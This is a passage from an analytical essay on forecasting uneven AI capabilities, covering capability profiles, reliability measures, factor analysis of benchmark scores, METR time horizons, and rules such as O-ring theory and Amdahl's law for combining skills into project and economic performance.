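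To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues do the following:

1. They keep the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring.
2. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve.
3. They read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time, much as METR does with the length of tasks.

Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Copying the level-5 questions 500 times would pull its average score below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Adding new models to the study wouldn't change its ability either. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team fixed its list of abilities in advance because methods that extract abilities from the pattern of scores across many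 models lack this stability.

The profiles can also predict failures. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task requires (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail because the task requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. Its level 4 on the third ability doesn't make up for this. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. It also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second requires higher levels of ability.

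This is the most promising of the methods for forecasting, since a forecaster mostly cares about tasks nobody has tried yet. But the first version covers only text, and it puts everything at level 5 and above in one category. Zhou and colleagues could add levels 7 and 8 for stronger models, but somebody would have to describe the work at those levels. A forecaster also can't tell from a task's demands how well a human rival would do, so people would still need to take the same tests.

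### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the same idea to jobs. They rated the demands of 19,535 test questions and merged abilities that questions usually require together, leaving eight abilities. They then estimated profiles for six models from Google and OpenAI.

The six profiles had very similar shapes. All the models were strong on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The best models stood out mainly in planning and in combining information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, nearly two levels of demand above the next best model's 2.37. If rival companies' models share the same weaknesses, the first company to fix one could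 gain an advantage that more factual knowledge would not provide. The evidence is limited, though, because the six models came from only two companies and several were small or old.

Prunty and colleagues analysed answers from 410 employees about what their work requires. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the abilities each activity needed. Planning, language and several kinds of memory ranked near the top for almost every activity. As a result, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the most suitable for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport.

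This doesn't mean that it could do any of them. The employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the job demands. Language may be vital to a receptionist's job, for example, without the job requiring exceptional skill at it. The employees also described how people do the work. Human programmers depend on planning and practised routines, but an AI may reach the same result in another way. Prunty and colleagues say that only trials in real workplaces can settle whether an AI can do a job. The researchers have not yet profiled any human workers for comparison.

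### Once in four tries, or every time

All these profiles can hide the difference between a model that can do something and one that does it reliably. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and each try is independent. Its chance of at least one success in four tries (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. Its chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A model that always gets the same 90 questions out of 100 right and the other ten wrong has the same average, but it scores 90% on both measures. A large gap between the measures therefore suggests inconsistency, while a low score on both suggests a missing ability. The once-in-four figure is more relevant where someone can recognise a correct answer. Otherwise the all-four figure is more relevant, particularly because small error rates compound over the many steps of a project.

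*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to easy questions. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

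The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the lenient measure, which required only one success, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which required a correct answer on every try and every variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the strict measure with 92.4%. Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google's own best model came third. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

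The top five models' errors seem to be concentrated in particular families of questions. With four tries at each of four variants, a model has to give sixteen right answers to get a whole family right. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would do that in only about 61% of families, and the top five did far better. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving a model more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. A forecaster should therefore worry more about errors in contests that depend on reading a screen, a map or a factory floor than in those that take place entirely in text.

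These error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. The team kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it may slightly favor newer models, since the team chose questions that earlier models had failed.

People are not perfectly reliable either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people answered everyday questions about cause and effect and got 71% right on average. Small changes in wording often made both the people and the study's 46 language models fail. People also tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, and even defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A model that succeeds every time on 86% of families might be less reliable than an air traffic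 controller but more reliable than a tired clerk, and a forecaster can't tell without testing human rivals on the same variants.

Errors also differ in severity. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared code that a leading model and human experts wrote for the same data analysis, measuring how much the answers varied and how large the errors were. The model did not consistently match the experts. Most benchmarks would have recorded only the average, but a bank or an army can lose more from one enormous mistake than it gains from a thousand slightly better decisions. It is therefore worth recording the worst error alongside the success rate, for both people and models.

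## Check how far skills improve together

A profile describes a system at one moment, but a forecaster needs to know how it will change. Suppose a company's AI is superb at designing drugs but poor at operating the software that runs a laboratory. If the two skills have always improved together, with software use about two years behind, we can forecast one from the other. If they improve for unrelated reasons, we need to forecast each separately, because progress in drug design would barely help us predict when the company could run a laboratory without staff.

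### What a common factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. Researchers use factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. They now apply it to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

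Here are some invented scores. "Computer use" means working through a screen with ordinary programs, as an office worker would.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 8% |
| D | 90% | 70% | 6% |

The correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would mean none. It is also 0.8 between mathematics and computer use, and 0.6 between coding and computer use. The simplest explanation is that each model has some general level of ability:

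z = λg + e

Here z is the model's score on a test after we subtract the test's average and divide by its standard deviation, g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and e is whatever is left over. Many studies use a close relative, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum is the first component. With k tests and an average correlation of r̄, its share of the variation is at least

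(1 + (k − 1) r̄) / k

and often not much more. In the example this is (1 + 2 × 0.73) / 3, or 82%. Most psychologists would be amazed to find a general factor that large in people.

Yet every model in the table gets at least 60% in mathematics and at most 8% in computer use. The common factor doesn't reflect this gap, because the calculation subtracts each test's average, which removes the difference between an easy test and a hard one. If all four models scored ten times higher at computer use, the common factor would be the same. It shows that a model that is better at one skill tends to be better at the others, even if every model is bad at some of them.

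Real models show the same combination. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models some tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, the player looks for a token hidden in one of several boxes and must avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it got only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also got a written description that added no information. The eleven people who took the test did about equally well either way.

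### One factor or several

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors there are. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. These results are closer than they sound, because Burnell's factors were correlated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a few such components to predict how models would do on harder tasks, which is roughly what a forecaster wants to do.

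Later work found an even larger common factor, but also hints that it was shrinking. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that this factor captured 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for people. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to release reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at hard mathematics.

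That fall is unreliable because the last group contained only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Krakauer agrees that there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

High correlations can also mislead. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a study that covers many years will find high correlations even if the skills are unrelated. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve for a similar reason: both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. It warns that a wide spread of release dates tends to raise such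 figures.

It matters a lot why skills improve together, even if they all rise over time and the date predicts them well. If they improve together only because companies pay to improve everything, the pattern could end when the companies stop paying.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but some of the separate factors didn't, and progress on one benchmark could come with worse performance on another. Many entries were modified copies of a few base models, which the researchers tried to correct for. The ranking also leaves out the strongest systems, whose owners don't publish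 them.

### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put general capability on one scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, so that the scale keeps working after models reach the top of the older ones. Its basic formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

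The index predicts most benchmark scores well, but Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. There are also separate versions for mathematics, software and hacking. Comparing how fast they rise doesn't show which skill is improving fastest, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. These versions can still show that one company's models are better at mathematics than their general index would suggest.

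In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also looked at what was left after removing the general factor. That factor, the first component, captured about half the variation in an earlier set of 39 benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

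Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves the ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and that didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics too. This is only mild evidence for the contingent world, because a deep ability could coexist with some specialisation.

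### Similar growth from different starting points

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) helps show how far behind the weak skills are, which correlations between models don't measure. It applied the time horizon to nine existing benchmarks. For some of them, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does in software and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

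| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

METR also tested models on questions about videos, but the models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so a time horizon made little sense there.

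Similar growth rates don't make a gap disappear. If two horizons both double every four months, one that starts 50 times shorter stays 50 times shorter forever. What the forecaster gets is a fixed delay. It takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to multiply a horizon by 50, which at four months each is just under two years. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. For self-driving, a delay would be the wrong model, because 20 months per doubling is so much slower that the gap with software would grow about fivefold every year. (Tesla is only one company, and a competitor such as Waymo may have improved faster.)

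We can check this forecast against *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, which contains 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to file an expense claim by matching receipts to emails and bank records, finding employee details in an old report, and reacting to an email that changes the task halfway through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes.

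If the horizon for computer use was between one and two minutes in March 2025, a hundredth to a fiftieth of the roughly 100 minutes for software, doubling every four months would have brought it to between 13 and 27 minutes by June 2026. If we treat all the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks as 1.6 hours long and use METR's usual slope, a 20.6% success rate implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. This estimate is crude, but a forecaster who had assumed a two-year delay would have done well.

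Newer models are better still. Vellum, a company that sells AI software, reproduces a figure from Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7%, though the test conditions may have differed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has results for its November successor on several of the traditional weak points:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
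| Robot tasks in simulation | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 3.4 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1, partial credit) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 1.5 |

The last column treats each score as a chance of success and divides the new odds by the old, which is fairer than comparing percentage points when some scores are already near 100%. Robotics and charts improved more than coding, as we would expect if weak skills were catching up, but this is one release from one company, and the robotics test was simulated. The computer-use score is also misleadingly high. It includes credit for unfinished work and comes from a revised test, so it can't be compared with the 20.6% or the 41.7%. A half-finished expense claim is of little use to someone who needs it filed,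 yet with partial credit Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on the June tests, well over twice its rate of finished tasks.

### Why some skills lag

When a program can check the answer, a developer can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and reward each success. This is the usual explanation for why skills in mathematics and code are so far ahead. The best evidence is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming. METR's November results, in which models did much worse at research tasks that require judgement, also fit this explanation.

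But the fourth measure, WeirdML, doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A program checks these answers too, yet progress didn't speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for this sort of setting, but cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data. If that suggestion is right, it isn't enough for a skill to be easy to check, because developers also have to decide that it's worth training.

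Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical version of this idea. Training changes a model in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training tasks. The gain in skill i from one step is roughly

ΔCᵢ ≈ −η ⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the model's errors grow fastest, η is the size of the step, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction that would improve skill i most. The angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. If moving against the errors also happens to be good for skill i, the skill improves for free. If the directions are unrelated, it stays where it was. The "deep" and "contingent" worlds therefore differ in how closely the directions for different skills line up.

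Shu and Wei expect bigger models to stay uneven if the training objective stays narrow, and neglected skills to recover once developers train for them directly. They haven't tested either prediction. They also prove that improving one skill leaves less training for the others, but the proof assumes that skills don't help each other and that the amount of training is fixed, whereas AI companies keep increasing it.

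Many jobs also depend on information that the AI never receives. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why nobody had automated email, even though models could already write emails quickly and well. A researcher there looked through recent emails and found that the AI wouldn't have known whether the researcher wanted the job on offer, or what two people had agreed in an earlier conversation. METR likewise says its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of work for a new hire rather than for someone who knows the project.

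But giving the AI access to everything might not fix this. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the missing information was usually somewhere on the computer, or the AI could get it by asking a simulated user. The AI systems still forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived midway and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Perception is also a cause, but probably a shrinking one. The original *OSWorld* attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR found a similarly short horizon on WebArena, where models could read a page's underlying text instead of looking at a picture, so perception can't have been the whole problem. By *OSWorld 2.0*, basic control of the screen was no longer the main difficulty. The box-searching test and models' visual errors on Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of easy questions,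 suggest that some weakness remains.

A skill can also look years behind because mistakes in it do more harm, even if the AI is just as good at it. On METR's average slope, the 99% time horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or 7.7 halvings. At four months per doubling, AI would be able to do a job that requires 99% reliability roughly two and a half years after an equally long job that requires only 50%. METR has too little data on very high success rates for anyone to trust the exact figure, but the need for reliability may be part of why self-driving cars have taken so long.

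### Will the gaps close?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. She gives some of the causes above and adds two that matter a great deal in a contest.

One of Toner's arguments is that an army's AI has an enemy with every reason to fool it, unlike an AI that helps a chemistry group with its research. The other is that the physical world affects even work that seems purely mental. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own equipment, including one piece with a takeaway container taped to it. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but only because of decades spent tinkering in laboratories. Many of Toner's examples of AI failing, such as miscounting how often two lines cross, come from models that are now obsolete,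 but these two arguments don't depend on them.

Toner accepts that AI could eventually become better than people at nearly everything, and that it could be very disruptive long before then. Toner claims that the order in which AI develops skills, and the time between them, will determine who gains power along the way.

The first of two main arguments on the other side is that models are learning something general, so their weak skills will improve without special attention. The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which experienced workers judged AI results on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. AI seemed to improve across a wide range of tasks, rather than suddenly on tasks of one particular length. This makes it less likely that large areas of office work will stay out of AI's reach. But all the tasks were text-based,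 so the study leaves out several of the skills that Toner expects to lag.

The second argument is that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner says that supporters of this view might be right. The argument is most convincing for weaknesses that a company can test on its own computers, such as reading charts. It is less convincing for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. A million automated researchers could invent better ways to learn from old decisions, but they would still have to wait for next year's sales figures.

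The gaps could also close even if neither argument is right. Epoch AI points out that developers could keep buying training data for one skill after another. From the outside, this would look like general learning until the money ran out or a rival started a contest that nobody had trained the system for. The difference is crucial because general strategic advantage means winning contests that nobody prepared the system for.

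To tell these possibilities apart, someone could write tests of twenty obscure skills, keep them secret, and give them to each new model for several years. A program should be able to check about half of them easily, and the rest should need expert judges or a human opponent. Scores on all twenty should rise roughly in step with Epoch's index if models are learning something general, but much more slowly than public scores if developers are training models on each skill separately. The organisers could then publish half of the tests of each kind and time how long developers take to fix the weaknesses they reveal. Automated research should keep shortening those times, including for the skills that need human judges. Toner's view would be much stronger if fixes sped up only for skills that a program could check.

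## Choose a rule for how skills combine

Forecasters need a combination rule, a formula that turns levels on separate skills into performance on a whole project. Without one, even a forecaster who knew exactly how good an AI system would be in 2029 at every skill a drug company needs couldn't tell how well it would run a drug company. People who quote a model's average score have already chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing, and it is often the wrong one.

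### Average, weakest link and product

Imagine a project with n steps, where qᵢ is the chance that the system gets step i right. The simplest rules for Q, the performance on the whole project, are:

- average: Q = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n
- weakest link: Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)
- product: Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The average suits work in which a good result on one step makes up for a bad result on another, as in a school exam. The weakest link suits a convoy, which travels no faster than its slowest ship. The product suits a project that fails if any step fails, provided the failures are independent.

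The product rule is the core of O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) named after a part of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer's q is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when a given worker does the step, which makes it a little broader than a chance of success. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off the value.

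Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't swap one good chef for two mediocre ones. If the same is true of strategists, Karnofsky's several hundred million copies of an AI would plan no better than one.

Here is a ten-step project under each rule. The system starts at 0.99 on nine steps and 0.5 on the other one.

| Rule | At the start | Weak step rises to 0.99 | Nine strong steps rise to 1 instead |
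|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Fixing the weak step improves performance by a barely noticeable 5% under the averaging rule, but roughly doubles it under the other two. Perfecting the other nine steps does very little under any of the three rules.

The weakest-link and product rules give the system similar scores here, but they can imply different winners in a contest. Suppose the system's rival is a human team that gets each step right 90% of the time. The team's weakest link is 0.9, far better than the system's 0.5, but its product is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, which is worse than the system's 0.46. A system with one serious weakness can therefore beat a team that has none, because the team's small risks of error add up over ten steps. So finding something the AI is bad at doesn't show that people are safe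 from it.

Under the product rule, fixing a weak step also helps more when the other steps are good. Raising the weak step from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 7 percentage points to the project's success rate if the other nine steps are at 0.8, and 45 points if they are at 0.99. So as their systems improve, AI companies have more reason to fix the remaining weak skills.

Economists often use a more flexible formula with constant elasticity of substitution:

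Q = (w₁q₁^ρ + … + wₙqₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The w's are weights that add up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one skill makes up for less of another. The formula approaches the weighted average as σ grows without limit, and the weakest link as σ falls to zero. At σ = 1 it becomes the geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the nth root of the product, so it ranks systems in the same order as the product does, although the numbers are higher (0.92 instead of 0.46 in the example). People who disagree about whether a few peaks are enough often disagree about the value of σ.

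### How fast the whole project can go

The same problem arises with speed. If AI does a share a of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. Even an infinitely fast AI would only raise it to 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

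Most of the speedup also comes very late. If people still do 5% of the work, the project goes 17 times faster. If they do 1%, it goes 50 times faster, and automating that last 1% doubles the speed to 100 times.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where a robot took over soldering the cables. It estimates that this stage could handle 81% to 99% more motors per hour, but that the factory as a whole would make only about 5% more. The stage had taken up roughly a tenth of the 53 minutes each motor needs, so even an infinitely fast robot would have raised the factory's output by only about 11%.

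The 90% in the formula must be a share of working time, not of the number of tasks. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance reviews, warns that the cases left for people may take more work than average. If people keep a tenth of the tasks but those tasks take 30% of the working time, the project goes only 3.3 times faster.

A company that works nine times faster than its rivals, finishing in eight months what takes them six years, will probably still beat them, even though its people are a bottleneck. The limit matters more when the rivals have the same AI, because then every company is held to about a ninefold speedup. The first to remove the human step could become eleven times as fast as the others.

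### Retries and checks

So far the system has had one attempt at each step. If it can try k times and somebody can tell which attempt worked, its chance of success at a step rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Seven attempts at the weak step raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.992 and the ten-step project's from 0.46 back up to 0.91, so retries almost eliminate the weakness without any improvement in the AI.

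Repeated attempts only help if the failures are due to chance. On the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time in METR's tests, seven more attempts would probably have failed too.

It also depends on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts all good work but lets through a fraction m of the bad work, and the system keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted work is good is

q / (q + m(1 − q))

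If a step has a success rate of 0.5, a checker that misses one bad result in ten gives a success rate of 0.91, however many attempts the system makes. With no checker, m is 1 and the rate stays at 0.5. In mathematics, Lean brings m close to zero, but no similar checker exists for judging a poetry course like Fable's. This is why retries help most with the skills AI is already best at.

The timing of checks also matters. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done the rest of the figure acceptably. If a project has ten steps with a 90% success rate each, a team that checks only at the end will need an average of 2.9 attempts at the whole project, or 29 steps, to succeed. A team that checks each step and redoes failures as it goes will need about 11 steps.

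But checks take up people's time, and sometimes it is better to have fewer of them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, work out when. In their model, a person who checks an AI's work and sends it back until it is right spends t/q on a step, where t is the time for one attempt. If the AI does several steps in a row and the person checks only the last, the cost is the last step's t divided by the product of all the q's. Here is one of their examples, with the times read as minutes:

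| Step | Doing it by hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A manager who looks at each step separately would give A and B to a person and C to the AI, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time. Giving all three to the AI and checking only C takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Although the AI fails at B 70% of the time, letting it fail and start again still takes less human time than stopping for a person to do the work.

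This assumes that the final check catches every mistake, that it takes no longer after three steps than after one, and that failed attempts do no harm. These assumptions are reasonable for a data analysis but very poor for a naval blockade.

The model also predicts sudden changes. Slightly better AI may not change how a firm works until handing over a longer run of steps becomes worthwhile, and then the firm hands over several at once. There is some evidence that firms already hand over steps in runs. Demirer and colleagues combined data on what people use Claude for with lists of the steps in various jobs and business processes. The steps that people gave to AI were consecutive far more often than they would be by chance, and people were more likely to give AI a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring steps.

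A January 2026 report by Anthropic suggests how much correction can help. When customers' software sent Claude a single request, Claude succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In conversations, where people could correct it along the way, that rose to about 19 hours. The comparison is rough because the 19 hours is an extrapolation, Claude did the estimating, and people choose which tasks to bring to it. But a more than fivefold gap is large enough that a forecaster should ask whether the contest allows correction.

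### Reverse salients

Hughes's term "reverse salient" came from the history of electrical power, where one unsolved problem often held up a whole system. Mollick applies it to AI, using slides as an example. AI companies had long tried to get their models to make PowerPoint presentations by writing code. The models had been able to summarise a book accurately for over a year, but their slides were dull. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw a whole slide as a single picture, and the presentations improved dramatically. The summarising had barely changed, but the weakness in making slides had obscured how good the rest of the system was.

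Mollick's other example shows the effect of a bottleneck that no one has fixed yet. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, thorough surveys of medical studies. The AI screened over 146,000 citations and did in two days what would normally take about twelve work-years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases.

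The work still needs an expert, so it isn't fully automated, but it is much faster. Twelve work-years is about 3,000 working days, and even if the expert spent a whole week on each review, the job would go almost 50 times faster. The remaining expert might matter most to someone forecasting unemployment among reviewers, but someone forecasting which of two drug companies will understand the medical literature better should care most about the speedup.

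Mollick advises watching bottlenecks rather than benchmarks, and says we won't get much warning before one is overcome. That seems right for outsiders, who see only the finished product, but a developer that tests the weak component separately should be able to anticipate it.

### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole countries. We have 100 million times more transistors in our desktop computers than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk with the same title, Jones estimates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy.

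Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation that output would rise by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs.

That figure depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. If a share s of the inputs becomes unlimited and σ is below 1, the constant-elasticity formula multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). When s is one half, an elasticity of 0.2 gives the same 19% increase, 0.3 gives 35%, 0.5 doubles output, and 0.8 multiplies it by 16. A forecaster who uses the 19% figure should therefore be able to justify a very low elasticity.

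There is some evidence for one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They cite estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

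Their history of automation is also relevant to jagged systems. Suppose American businesses had never automated any task that people still did by hand in 1950, but machines had kept improving at everything else. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. Making machines better at what they already did added little compared with extending them to new tasks. If AI is similar, higher peaks matter less than more of them. (To find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they themselves call "heroic".)

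They then simulate two futures. If AI continues past patterns, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates only modestly for decades, because it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Similarly, half the gain in the speed calculation came with the last 1%.

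*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's product to a single worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In the ten-step example, if a person does the weak step and the extra time raises their success rate on it from 0.5 to 0.8, the project's success rate rises from 0.46 to 0.73. The speed formula leaves out this improvement because it assumes people use the saved time only to finish sooner.

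Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be worthwhile only when firms automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* gets a similar result from a different cause. People learn from doing related tasks, so if a machine could do only some of them, workers would still do those themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the first few tasks in the group therefore adds little or nothing, while automating the remainder adds a lot. This makes the average share of tasks that AI can do a poor guide for forecasters. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans recommends asking what remains after automation and how the remaining tasks fit together.

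Anthropic's January report shows how much the choice of rule can matter with real data. From a million conversations, it estimated how much AI speeds up various tasks, then combined the estimates using different elasticities:

| Elasticity between the tasks in a job | Extra US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points |
| 1 | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 points |

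The AI is equally good in every row, but the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest.

An elasticity taken from one model can be badly wrong in another. Anthropic puts speedups into the formula where this section first put success rates. At an elasticity of 0.5, that gives the same answer as Amdahl's law, which is 9.2 for the earlier example. Using Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 in the same formula would give only 2.7. Their figure doesn't fit here because their model lets people move from the fast tasks to the slow ones, and the formula for speedups doesn't.

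### Ways round a weak step

All these rules assume a fixed list of steps. The best argument for expecting a few superhuman skills to be enough is that people who badly want to win will change the list.

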